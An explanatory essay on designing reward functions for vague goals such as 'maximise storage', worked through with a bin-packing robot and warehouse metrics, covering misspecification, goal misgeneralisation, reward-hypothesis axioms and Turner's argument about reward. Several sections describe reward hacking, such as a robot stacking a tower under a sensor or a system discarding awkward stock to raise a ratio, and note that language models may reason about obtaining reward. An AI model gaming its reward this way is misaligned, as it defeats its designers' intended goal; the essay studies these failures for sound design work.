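# Specifying reward functions for vague objectives such as maximising storage utilisation

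## Reward functions and vague goals

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number after each step, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists successes of the method, including controllers for atmospheric balloons and for the plasma in fusion reactors, and programs that beat the best human Go players.

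Someone has to supply a reinforcement learner's reward function. This is easy for Go, because the rules of the game determine who has won. Most everyday instructions don't come with a rule for judging success. A new employee told to "maximise storage" in a warehouse can usually work out what the manager means, but a reinforcement learner receives only numerical rewards, so someone has to turn the instruction into a rule for calculating them.

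### States, actions and returns

Suppose a robot arm stands between a table of boxes and an empty 100-litre bin. The *state* at a given moment is which boxes are in the bin, how they are positioned, and which remain on the table. An *action* is anything the robot can do in that state, such as picking up a box and setting it down at a particular spot and angle. The *policy* is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each state. The *reward function* assigns a number to each step. A simple one gives one point for every litre of box volume placed in the bin.

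Training aims at the total, not at any single reward. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the *return* as the sum of the rewards from a given moment onwards, where a *discount factor* γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 shrinks the later ones:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

If the robot packs boxes of 30, 20 and 40 litres in that order, the return with γ = 1 is 30 + 20 + 40 = 90. With γ = 0.9, it is 30 + 0.9 × 20 + 0.81 × 40 = 80.4. Packing the same boxes from largest to smallest raises the γ = 0.9 return to 40 + 0.9 × 30 + 0.81 × 20 = 83.2.

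The bin ends up equally full in both cases, so the discount factor alone makes the difference. For this reason, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) treats the reward function and the discount factor as a pair that together rank whole runs of behaviour. According to Murphy, discounting is useful because it keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task never ends and favours policies that get results sooner. But setting the discount factor, γ, too low does harm. If γ is zero, only the immediate reward counts, so the robot has no incentive to place the 40-litre box where it leaves room for anything else.

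### What training does to a policy

An untrained robot packs more or less at random. Policy gradient methods adjust its policy directly, changing the parameters a little at a time in whatever direction raises the average return. Other methods estimate the return from each action in each state, choose the action with the highest estimate, and correct that estimate after every step. Suppose the robot's estimate for laying a 30-litre box flat in the corner is 50. It does so, earns 30, and reaches a state where the highest estimate is 40. With γ = 0.9, the step now looks worth 30 + 0.9 × 40 = 66. The method then moves the old estimate part of the way towards 66. If it moves a tenth of the way, 50 becomes 51.6. The robot must also try an action at random now and then, or it might never discover that the box fits better on its side.

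This calculation does not include the designer's purpose. The designer may have chosen litres because warehouse space is expensive, and may assume that customers want their goods back undamaged, but the robot receives only the number 30. As *MLREF* (2026) notes, the reward is the only part of the learner's objective that contains any information about the task.

### Ambiguous, vague and incomplete goals

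In everyday speech people call almost any loose instruction vague. Philosophers and software engineers separate several faults, which call for different repairs.

An instruction is *ambiguous* when it has several distinct meanings. "Storage" can mean the room available for goods or the goods that occupy it, so "maximise storage" could mean clearing the shelves or filling them. Even a manager who means "fill them" leaves a choice among several formulas. A speaker can settle an ambiguity by declaring which meaning they had in mind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry, but somebody has to notice it first. Berry, Kamsties and Krieger (2003), in *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification*, discuss a rule for a water tank: shut off the pumps if the level remains above 100 metres for more than four seconds. "The level" could be the mean, the median, the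 root mean square or the minimum over those four seconds. The engineers assumed the minimum, so with large, fast waves in the tank, the water could stand dangerously high without triggering the shut-off. The four readings agree in still water, and Berry and colleagues admit that they had read the rule the same way and seen no ambiguity because they did not know about the waves. A rule about how full a warehouse should be raises the same problem, since stock rises and falls through the day.

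A *vague* instruction has no sharp boundary. "Keep the bin nearly full" clearly rules out a bin at 40 per cent and clearly allows one at 98, but a bin at perhaps 85 per cent is a borderline case that more measurement would not settle. Asking the manager what they meant can resolve an ambiguity, but here the manager has no exact figure in mind and can only choose one, say 90 per cent. If the robot then earns a point for each bin at or above 90 per cent and nothing otherwise, it has no incentive to pack a bin to 97 rather than 90, or to improve one from 70 to 85. A designer can replace the step with an S-shaped curve, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science presents as a model of how people apply words like "tall", but must still choose where the curve rises and how steeply. A phrase such as "well packed" also leaves open which qualities count, such as tightness or ease of unloading,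 and how much weight each should get.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science instead classes vagueness as a form of ambiguity in which the possible readings lie close together. "Taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm" are both ways of making "tall" precise, whereas the two meanings of "bat" are unrelated. However vagueness is classified, the distance between readings matters to a designer, because a poor guess about "nearly full" will usually waste a few per cent of the space, while a wrong guess about "storage" can reverse the task.

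An *incomplete* instruction leaves out things that matter. "Fill the bin" is clear enough, but it doesn't specify how much weight the bin can bear or that the eggs should go on top of the tins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) entry distinguishes such gaps from ambiguity, although some of the software engineers whom Berry and colleagues cite treat missing information as one of its sources. The entry's example is an order of filet mignon, which does not specify whether the meat should be cooked or raw. A waiter infers from the setting that it should be cooked, and a butcher infers that it should be raw. A reward function's gaps are not filled in this way. Whatever the formula omits has no effect on the reward, so a robot that earns points by the litre gets as much for putting eggs under the tins as for putting them on top.

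### Proxies, misspecified rewards and reward hacking

The *intended goal* is what the people who set the task want, whether or not anyone has written it down. Often nobody can measure it directly, so the designer has to use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, give the example of a car passenger's discomfort, which a designer cannot penalise directly and has to replace with a proxy such as a satisfaction score. For the bin, the intended goal might be a full load of undamaged goods, and the proxy a sensor reading of the pile's height.

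Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, distinguish the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (the objective the designer builds in) and the revealed specification (what the system does). Problems can arise when the design specification doesn't match what the designer wants, or when the system's behaviour doesn't match the design specification.

A reward function ranks policies by their return, and it is *misspecified* when it ranks a policy that the designer would reject above one that the designer would accept. Suppose the height sensor hangs over the middle of the bin and the robot earns a point per centimetre. A single tower of boxes under the sensor then earns more than an even load that fills three quarters of the bin, although the tower leaves most of the bin empty. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses a stricter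 standard, under which a reward is misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the ordering of the true objective. Few practical reward functions would meet that standard, because it also rules out swapping two packings that the designer would gladly accept, which the first definition allows.

A misspecified reward may do no harm if the robot never finds the tower. If the robot does find it, the result is *reward hacking*, or specification gaming, in which the system gets a high return in a way that fails the intended goal. This requires no intent, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earned more reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a similar case, a robot that learns to trigger a sensor without completing its task, and adds, citing formal work by Skalse and colleagues, that most practical reward functions can be hacked to some degree. Dharna and colleagues give the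 example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter and could end up hiding things under tables and in the wrong cabinets. Animals can also exploit rewards in this way. Rudner and Toner describe a captive dolphin in Mississippi that earned fish for bringing rubbish to its handler. It stored rubbish in a corner of its habitat and tore off small pieces, each of which earned a fish.

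### When the reward is right and the system still learns another goal

A system can also go wrong under a faultless reward function. Suppose the designer wants to reward the robot by the litre, and the largest boxes on the table during training are always blue. "Take the largest box" and "take the blue box" then earn the same return, so the rewards do not distinguish between them. Later the warehouse changes supplier and the blue boxes are now the small ones, but the robot keeps picking them as skilfully as before. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. Saying the robot has the goal "take the blue box" means only that its behaviour fits that goal, and implies nothing about an inner desire.

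Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, demonstrated the effect in a simulated world where an agent earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres correctly, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that took a wrong order, the agent followed that too and kept collecting negative rewards, even though it could observe them. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which they classify as a failure of capability. Their definition of goal misgeneralisation requires that the system could still achieve the intended goal in the new situation but competently does something else. An earlier definition, by Di Langosco and colleagues, requires goal-directed behaviour that earns low reward, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*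 (2026) observes that this definition never formally states what counts as low.

The cause in such cases is the situations the agents were trained in. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, agents were rewarded for collecting apples and could pick up shields against monsters. All the agents had the same reward function, but their training episodes differed in length. Agents trained only on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, kept gathering shields at the expense of apples after the monsters had gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced periods without monsters, and behaved almost identically to those trained on 200-step episodes.

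In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) worked out how rare the situations that distinguish the wrong goal from the right one must be for training to leave the wrong goal in place. Their example is a mouse in a maze whose cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" nearly always works. They call this a "proxy goal", meaning a goal that the learner may pick up rather than a measure that the designer chose. In the bin example, suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and small blue boxes turn up in 1 per cent of training runs. A robot that always takes the blue box but otherwise packs perfectly then loses at most 0.01 of average return. Training that only gets within 0.02 of the best possible average may well produce that robot. They propose having an adversary look for training situations in which the current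 policy falls furthest short of the best one. In their experiments this made goal misgeneralisation less common but did not eliminate it.

Researchers can partly predict which of several possible goals a system will learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given shape and colour in small mazes, then placed them in mazes with two objects, often ones they had not seen before. They gave each object a single score for each agent, and used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often. The predictions were right for about 90 per cent of the pairs not used to fit the scores, so the agents had fairly consistent preferences among objects that their training rewards had never covered. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from a first stage of training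 persisted through a second stage with a different goal. These are toy mazes, and a packing robot might learn to pursue quite different features. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the statement in *MLREF* that the choice of reward function "entirely determines" the behaviour a system learns.

A designer can identify which fault is responsible by calculating the return of the unwanted behaviour. The tower under the sensor earns a high return, so the reward function has to change. If reward is measured in litres, the robot that picks small blue boxes earns a low return, so the reward function can stay, and the training needs more tables on which the blue boxes are small. This check assumes that the reward function is also correct in the unusual situation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make the same assumption, but caution that in practice rewards may be misspecified in such cases.

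## Why the goal has to become a number

A robot packing a bin has to compare imperfect plans, because the boxes rarely fit together perfectly. One plan might leave a gap at the back, while another puts the heaviest box on top. Describing a well-packed bin may be easier than writing a good reward function, but the description doesn't tell the robot which of these plans is better, since neither meets it. The argument for a numerical reward starts with this need to compare plans, then adds stronger assumptions to justify using one number for each step.

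### From comparisons to sums

The learner has to get the comparison between better and worse runs through its training signal, but people don't have to start by writing that signal as a formula. They can watch pairs of runs and pick the better one, and a program can infer rewards from their choices. A system that already handles language can take instructions in words, though its developers needed a training signal to train it to do that.

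The robot can choose using only a ranking of outcomes if it knows what each action will lead to, but it needs numerical scores when it doesn't. A ranking can show that a bin filled to 100 per cent is better than one at 90, which is better than one at 75, but not how much better. Suppose the robot can pack a bin to 90 per cent for certain, or try a tighter arrangement that reaches 100 per cent half the time and 75 the other half, because a box sometimes slips. If every percentage point is worth the same, the gamble averages 87.5 and the robot should take the sure 90. But if a completely full bin saves the cost of a second lorry, the manager might score 100, 90 and 75 per cent as 10, 2 and 0. The gamble then averages 5, so the robot should take it over the sure 2. Both sets of scores rank the outcomes in the same order, so the robot can't make this choice from the ranking alone.

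A designer can measure how much better one fill level is than another by asking the manager about gambles. The designer gives a 75 per cent full bin a value of 0 and a full bin a value of 1, then asks what chance of the full bin, with the 75 per cent bin otherwise, would be exactly as good as a certain 90 per cent bin. An answer of 60 per cent gives the 90 per cent bin a value of 0.6, which is also its value if every percentage point counts equally. The manager who is worried about the second lorry would answer 20 per cent. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that such values can represent all of a person's preferences between gambles if those preferences meet four conditions. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) concludes that a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences it represents.

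Packing a bin takes many steps, each with its own reward, so the value of a whole run has to equal the sum of its step rewards. This is the most demanding assumption in the argument. Volume satisfies it, since boxes of 30 and 40 litres take up 70 litres in either order. Other things a manager cares about may not add up this way. For example, the two halves of a flat-pack wardrobe are worth a lot in the same delivery and very little in separate ones.

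Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, generalised this conclusion into the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal (quoted in Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*). The hypothesis has been influential enough that *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it as one of the three.

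### When preferences fit a sum

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out which preferences the hypothesis holds for. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible runs, and between gambles over runs. They proved that a summed reward can represent those preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms, the first four of which are von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

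*Completeness* requires the manager to compare every pair of options. The manager may judge a fuller bin and a faster job equally good, but having no view on how they compare violates the axiom. Some philosophers think that certain values, such as justice and mercy, can't be compared.

*Transitivity* rules out cyclic preferences. A manager who prefers tight loads to quick ones and quick loads to tidy ones must also prefer tight loads to tidy ones.

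*Independence* means that a preference between two options should not change when the same chance of a third outcome is added to both. Suppose the manager would rather have the heavy boxes at the bottom than at the back. The manager should still prefer them at the bottom if there is a 30 per cent chance that the customer cancels and the staff empty the bin, however the robot packed it.

*Continuity* requires that if a full bin is best, a 90 per cent bin is second and a 75 per cent bin is worst, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the 90 per cent bin. The manager who answered "60 per cent" was reporting such a break-even point.

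The new axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, concerns time. Suppose the robot has two ways of finishing a job, A and B, and the manager values A 10 points more. Then the robot places one more box before starting on either. With a discount factor of 0.9, A must still be better, and by 9 points. In general, if u is the value of a run and t is a step added at its beginning,

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

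where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. The added step can have a value of its own, and it can shrink the differences between what follows, but it can't reverse them. When all five axioms hold, the value of a run is the reward for its first step plus γ(t) times the value of the rest. This is the familiar return, except that the discount factor may vary from step to step.

Even without the fifth axiom, a designer could write the value of any run as a sum by defining each reward as the change in value since the previous step. But that reward might depend on everything since the start of the run, so calculating it could require a complete record of the run. The fifth axiom allows the reward to depend on the latest step alone. Standard training methods assume this kind of reward, which researchers call *Markov*.

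The theorem implies that doubling every reward leaves the goal unchanged, but adding a point to every step may not, because that can reward the robot for taking more steps. The preferences also determine the discount factor, so a designer who picks 0.9 to speed up training may be changing the goal. Finally, the preferences have to be about what actually happens. A manager may want the robot to stop if the sprinklers go off, but if they never go off in training, a robot that would stop and one that would carry on produce identical runs, so every reward function scores them the same.

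Psychologists have found that people's choices often violate the classical axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that stating a goal is separate from how people behave in pursuing it. This defends the theorem but is less helpful to a designer whose only evidence about the goal is a manager's inconsistent answers.

### A rule with absolute priority

A large penalty cannot enforce the rule "never block the fire exit, whatever you would gain", because any finite penalty still lets the robot trade some risk of blocking the exit for extra litres. Suppose the robot earns a point per litre and loses 1,000 points for blocking the exit. A plan with a 1 per cent chance of blocking it loses 10 points on average, so an extra 11 litres makes the plan worthwhile. Raising the penalty to 100,000 points only lowers the acceptable risk to about one in 10,000 for the same 11 litres.

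Preferences violate the continuity axiom if any chance of a forbidden outcome, however small, makes a plan worse than every safe plan. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) studies such preferences. Suppose one plan leaves a bin half full and the exit clear, while another is a gamble between a full bin with a clear exit and a blocked exit. The gamble is worse if there is any chance of a blocked exit and better if there is none. Continuity requires some probability of a blocked exit at which the two plans are equally good, and here no such probability exists.

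The mathematician Melvin Hausner had shown in the 1950s that preferences satisfying the other three classical axioms but not continuity can be represented by a list of numbers, compared in order like the letters of words in a dictionary. The robot would compare plans first by their chance of keeping the exit clear, and use litres only to break ties. Shakerinava and colleagues extended this result to tasks with many steps, where each step earns a list of rewards.

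Taken literally, such a rule may be stricter than the manager wants. If carrying any box carries a tiny risk of dropping it in front of the exit, and standing still carries none, the best plan under the rule is to leave the bin empty. Many people who say "whatever you would gain" probably consider a blocked exit very bad but not infinitely bad, and a large finite penalty can express that.

A penalty can also be enough when the designer knows the warehouse well. Suppose any two available plans either have the same chance of blocking the exit or differ by at least one percentage point, and no plan stores over 100 litres more than another. Any penalty above 10,000 points then always gives keeping the exit clear priority over storage. More generally, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that for any policy that assigns one fixed action to each state,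 some reward function makes that policy optimal. They consider this test too weak. Training on a complicated task seldom finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly. By that stricter test, they proved that one reward function can replace several only if the combined goal is a weighted sum of them. Strict priorities and minimum thresholds fail this test, except in trivial cases.

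### Limits on risk

The manager might accept some risk and ask for as many litres as possible with at most a 1 per cent chance of blocking the exit. Plan A packs 80 litres with no risk, and plan B packs 95 litres with a 2 per cent risk, so A is better because B breaks the limit. Suppose a coin toss now decides whether the robot follows the chosen plan or a third plan, C, which also packs 80 litres with no risk. Tossing between A and C still gives 80 litres with no risk. Tossing between B and C gives an average of 87.5 litres with a 1 per cent risk, which is within the limit, so B is now the better choice. Mixing each plan with the same alternative reversed the preference, which violates independence.

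The limit can also break continuity. Suppose plan D packs 95 litres at exactly 1 per cent risk. D beats A, which beats B, but mixing any amount of B into D pushes the risk over the limit and drops the mixture below A. Bowling and colleagues give an abstract example in which a constraint breaks both axioms. A cap on the yearly rate of incidents works this way, though the reversal looks odd for a single bin. Designers often handle such caps with separate methods for constrained problems instead of including them in the reward.

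How much risk the robot should take can also depend on the total packed so far. Suppose a customer needs 150 litres across two bins and rejects anything less, so the robot should maximise its chance of reaching 150. For the second bin, it can pack 60 litres safely or try a tall stack that holds 100 litres half the time and otherwise collapses, leaving nothing. The safe option is certain to succeed if the first bin holds 90 litres but certain to fail if it holds 60, in which case the robot should try the stack. The second bin looks the same in both cases, and a reward of one point per litre always gives the safe option the higher expected reward.

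The four classical axioms hold here, since the manager is maximising the chance of success. The fifth fails, because what happened with the first bin reverses the preference between ways of packing the second. Skalse and Abate proved more generally that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, if a new reward function ranks all conceivable runs in the same order as the old one, its return can differ only by rescaling and shifting. Economists usually model caution by giving each additional gain less weight, so that a sure 5 can beat an even chance of 11 or nothing, but no new Markov reward can transform the return in this way.

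The problem can be fixed by including the litres packed so far in the state. The robot can then tell the two situations apart, and a reward of one point for finishing with at least 150 litres expresses the goal exactly. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) calls such a running total the *stock*. The paper combines it with methods that track the whole spread of possible returns, and uses it for goals such as improving the average of the worst outcomes or keeping a quantity near a target. A manager who wants the warehouse about 85 per cent full has a goal of the second kind. In one of the paper's experiments, a single trained agent could finish the video game Pong with a range of scores, depending on the score the researchers requested through the stock.

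### Goals that depend on the past, or on what could happen

Some goals depend on earlier steps without involving any risk. Suppose the robot packs two bins in turn, sees only the one in front of it, and should make their labels face the same way, either both inwards or both outwards. Let the rewards for the first bin be a(in) and a(out), and for the second b(in) and b(out). Add up the totals for the two acceptable results:

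[a(in) + b(in)] + [a(out) + b(out)]

Then add up the totals for the two unacceptable ones:

[a(in) + b(out)] + [a(out) + b(in)]

The same four numbers appear in both sums, so no rewards can make both matching results score higher than both mismatched ones. Bowling and colleagues say a counterexample of this type violates the fifth axiom, because the first label decides which second label is better. Again the designer can fix this by adding to the state a record of which way the first label faces, then rewarding a second label that matches it.

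Adding a running total that can take 200 values turns each arrangement of boxes into up to 200 different situations, and the robot may need experience of many of them. The designer also has to know which facts about the past matter, and an incomplete instruction is unlikely to list them.

A goal may also concern what the robot *could* do. To keep every box retrievable, for example, the robot must avoid arrangements from which it could no longer reach a box, even if it never has to retrieve one. Skalse and Abate call such goals *modal*. They proved that an ordinary reward function can express a modal goal in any particular warehouse, because the designer can work out which arrangements trap a box and penalise those. But those arrangements depend on the width of the aisles and the reach of the arm, so the penalties may be wrong after a refit. No single ordinary reward function can express a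 modal goal in every environment, unless the modal part makes no real difference.

Researchers have proposed many richer ways of stating objectives. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares 17 of them, including temporal logic, which can state rules about the order of events, and rewards averaged over unlimited time. Among several of these, each can express a task that the others cannot, so switching to a richer formalism may solve one problem and create another. The repairs for the fire exit and the two bins are also still numerical, whether they use a ranked list, a 1 per cent limit or a count of litres. These cases weaken the claim that a single sum of step-by-step rewards is always enough, but they leave the rest of the argument for quantifying the goal largely intact.

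### Does a trained system pursue its reward?

A different objection concerns what training does with the number, not the use of a number. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that people wrongly infer "the trained system wants reward" from "training selects for high reward". The essay is about policy gradient methods, in which the reward makes whatever the system just did more or less likely in similar situations. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward", which sounds like something pleasant, with "cognition-updater".

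If an operator presses a button to reward the packing robot for each well-placed box, every press strengthens the habits that led to the good placement, such as turning long boxes on their side. The robot has never pressed the button itself, so training has never strengthened button-pressing. Turner argues that even if the robot later learned how the button works, it would have no particular reason to seize it. Turner calls a system a "reward optimizer" only if it would reliably choose getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward, and expects that training will not usually produce one.

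One reply is that training keeps whatever earns the most reward, so it should produce systems that aim at reward. Turner answers that selecting for reward equally selects for anything that always accompanies it. If the robot earns points exactly when it packs boxes well, a robot that aims at good packing and one that aims at points do equally well in training, so selection alone does not favour the second. Turner adds that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that care about reproductive success as such.

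Another reply is that theorems guarantee that certain learning methods will find the policy with the highest return. Those guarantees generally assume that the learner tries every action in every state often enough, and Turner notes that no real robot explores so thoroughly. The objection is weaker against systems that plan. A robot that simulates a hundred placements and carries out the one with the highest predicted reward is fairly literally aiming at its reward function, or at least at its estimate of it.

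Language models are the hardest case for Turner's prediction. Turner's argument relies on thoughts about reward being absent when reinforcement learning begins, but a language model has by then been trained on a great deal of text about rewards and grading. Turner acknowledges not having analysed that case. *Physics of RL* (2026) reports that reasoning about how to obtain reward has emerged in practice, and uses a simplified mathematical model to study when this should happen. The model divides a system's attempts into those that involve thinking about the reward and those that rely on habits specific to the task. Each approach improves with practice, and the more successful one becomes more common. Either can win when there is only one task, but with many different tasks, thinking about reward has an advantage if it transfers between tasks better than the habits do. Enough variety can then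 make it dominate even if it was rare at the start.

The essay calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, and no experiment has yet tested the model. If the model is roughly right, a general assistant graded on thousands of different tasks has more to gain from thinking about its reward than a robot trained only to pack bins, which has little to gain. Such reasoning does not by itself meet Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, because a system can work out what the grader wants and then do the task properly. The observations make reward optimizers more plausible, but they do not show that training has produced one.

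Turner also claims that reward does not measure how good an outcome is. This conflicts less than it seems to with the approach of Bowling and colleagues. Their theorem identifies which preferences a reward function can represent, but does not cover what a trained network will pursue. A designer can use a reward to rank policies, as the theorem describes, while training uses the same numbers to correct the network step by step.

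Rewards still need careful design despite this objection, because a robot can learn to stack towers under the height sensor without wanting points. But the objection does undermine the hope that a correct formula alone will give the robot the manager's goal. Turner wants designers to ask what a reward will reinforce, which depends partly on what the system tries. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, similarly argues that the solution a model learns can depend on the strategies it explores at the start.

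## What "maximise storage" can mean, and how to measure it

A designer has to decide what to count before asking what a reward will reinforce. O'Reilly's *Warehouse and Storage Layouts*, part of an operations management textbook, describes the manager's task as using the building's full volume, or "cube", while keeping handling costs low. A manager can work with that description, but a designer could turn it into several different formulas, some of which rank the same plans in opposite orders.

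### Four measures of one warehouse

Suppose a warehouse has 1,000 cubic metres of space. It holds 600 cubic metres of goods, in containers that take up 800 cubic metres because many are partly empty. The manager tells an automated system to maximise storage. The system can do nothing, consolidate the goods into 650 cubic metres of containers, bring in 200 cubic metres of empty boxes, or discard half the goods along with their containers.

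| Plan | Space occupied | Free space | Goods per container volume | Goods as a share of the building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Consolidate | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Bring in empty boxes | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Discard half the goods | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.30 |

Space occupied is the volume of the containers divided by the volume of the building, and free space is the rest. Goods per container volume measures how tightly the containers are packed, and for consolidation it is 600 ÷ 650, or 0.92. The last column is the volume of the goods divided by the volume of the building.

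A system that maximises space occupied will bring in the empty boxes, and one that maximises free space will throw out half the stock. Goods per container volume rewards consolidation, which is probably what the manager meant. Goods as a share of the building penalises discarding stock, but it gives the other three plans the same score, so repacking would not increase a learner's reward.

Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, recommends ranking some outcomes by hand and checking whether the reward function puts them in the same order. When Knox and colleagues tried this on nine published reward functions for self-driving cars, seven gave a higher score to a drive that crashes halfway than to staying parked. The warehouse manager would presumably rank consolidation first, then doing nothing, then the empty boxes, then discarding, but none of the four columns gives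 that order.

### How a good-looking ratio goes wrong

The right plan in the table has the highest ratio of goods to container volume, but a system could raise this ratio further by keeping only goods that fit neatly. Suppose that after consolidation, 400 cubic metres of tinned food fill 405 cubic metres of containers, while 200 cubic metres of bicycles and lampshades take up the other 245. Getting rid of the bicycles and lampshades would raise the score from 0.92 to 0.99 (400 ÷ 405). The score would be 1.00 if the building held only a single full crate.

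The same thing can happen with any average of this kind. The bicycles and lampshades have a ratio of 200 ÷ 245, or 0.82, and removing anything below the average raises it. If the system had a say in which deliveries to accept, it could get the same effect by turning down awkward ones, and a manager might take months to notice.

The obvious fix is to require the system to keep all the goods and to forbid extra containers. With the goods fixed at 600 cubic metres, free space and goods per container volume both improve only when the containers take up less room, so the two measures always rank packings in the same order. As with the scores for a single bin, they can still rank gambles differently. A certain 698 cubic metres of containers leaves more free space on average than an even chance of 650 or 750, but the gamble gives slightly more goods per container volume on average.

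### Which space counts

The table also depends on an agreed way to measure the volume of goods. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers* (2026) estimates how full a tote (a portable storage bin) is by adding up the rectangular volumes of the items in it. A bicycle wheel would count as the whole box around it. This is quick to calculate and usually close enough, but it overstates the volume of things that fit inside one another. Bartholdi and Hackman (2016), in *Warehouse & Distribution Science*, give the example of plastic liners for pickup trucks, which nest so that a stack needs little more room than a single liner. Ten nested liners would count as ten boxes, so a container full of them could be measured as several hundred per cent full.

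The volume of the building is also unclear. If the 1,000 cubic metres include the aisles, the plan with the empty boxes blocks every aisle, so nobody can fetch anything. If they exclude the aisles, a designer can raise the score by widening the aisles and counting less of the building as storage.

A position can also be empty without being available. Many warehouses store pallets in lanes several deep and keep each lane for one product, so that workers don't have to move one product to reach another. Suppose a lane four pallets deep starts full and one pallet leaves each day. It holds four pallets, then three, two and one, which averages 62.5 per cent of its capacity, and no other product can use the gaps until the last pallet has gone. The trade calls this waste *honeycombing*. A reward for free space would count those gaps as useful.

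*Warehouse Storage*, a course text, quotes a comparison of two layouts for the same floor from a later edition of Bartholdi and Hackman's book. Lanes one pallet deep give 196 positions, and a forklift can reach all of them directly. Lanes two deep need fewer aisles and give 280 positions, but only 140 are directly accessible. A reward for the number of positions favours the deeper lanes. Bartholdi and Hackman instead measure waste as the floor space, including aisles, that is unoccupied but unavailable to other products, multiplied by the time it stays that way. In their example of a product that arrives four pallets at a time, lanes two deep waste the least when the aisle is less than four pallets wide, and lanes four deep waste less when it is wider.

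### When to measure, and for how long

Goods as a share of the building is more informative when measured after the next delivery. Suppose 300 cubic metres of containers arrive with 225 cubic metres of goods inside. The warehouse that did nothing has room for 200 cubic metres of containers, which bring its goods to 750. The consolidated warehouse has room for the whole delivery and reaches 825. The one full of empty boxes has no room for any of it and stays at 600, while the one that discarded half its stock ends up with 525. The scores are 0.75, 0.83, 0.60 and 0.53, which rank the warehouses in the same order as the manager does.

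So a measure that couldn't distinguish between three of the plans on Monday might do so by Friday. But every order shipped lowers the score, so a system that controls dispatch would score highest by never shipping anything.

Amazon uses almost the same phrase for a number that sellers want to keep low. In Amazon's *Monthly inventory storage fees*, a seller's "storage utilization ratio" is the average daily volume in storage divided by the average daily volume shipped, over the past 13 weeks. A seller with 600 cubic metres in storage who ships 5 a day has a ratio of 120 days, or about 17 weeks. This is roughly how long the goods stay in the warehouse, because in a steady state the stock equals the rate of flow multiplied by the average stay (Little's law, explained in Bartholdi and Hackman's textbook). Amazon's *2024 FBA monthly inventory storage fee and aged inventory surcharge changes* lists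 a surcharge that starts at 26 weeks and goes up at 39. A system told to maximise this ratio would fill the shelves with goods that nobody buys.

The method of averaging matters as well. Bartholdi and Hackman consider a product that sells at a steady rate, with two weeks' supply arriving at once. If the warehouse reserves one large location for it, that location is half full on average. Suppose instead that the stock goes into two smaller locations, and workers empty the first before starting on the second. In the first week one location is half full on average and the other is full, so utilisation is 75 per cent. In the second week the product occupies only one location, which is half full on average. The mean over the two weeks is 62.5 per cent. With k locations the figure is

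1 − (1/2k) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k)

which gives about 74 per cent for four locations. But the gain depends on another product moving into each location as it empties. If none does, the building is exactly as empty as before, and the higher figure comes entirely from leaving the vacant locations out of the calculation.

According to the *Errata for Warehouse & Distribution Science*, an earlier version of the textbook wrongly assumed that average utilisation equals average stock divided by average space used. In the example with two locations, the average stock is one location's worth and the average space used is one and a half locations, so the division gives 67 per cent instead of 62.5. Both numbers are legitimate, but using them as rewards weights the days differently. Rewarding the ratio each day counts a nearly empty day as much as a busy one, whereas dividing the month's totals gives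 busy days more weight.

Whether consolidation is worth doing can depend on the length of the period. Suppose it costs £1,000 in wages and frees 150 cubic metres, which the manager can rent out for £2 per cubic metre a week, or £300 a week in total. The plan loses £700 over one week but gains £2,900 over 13 weeks.

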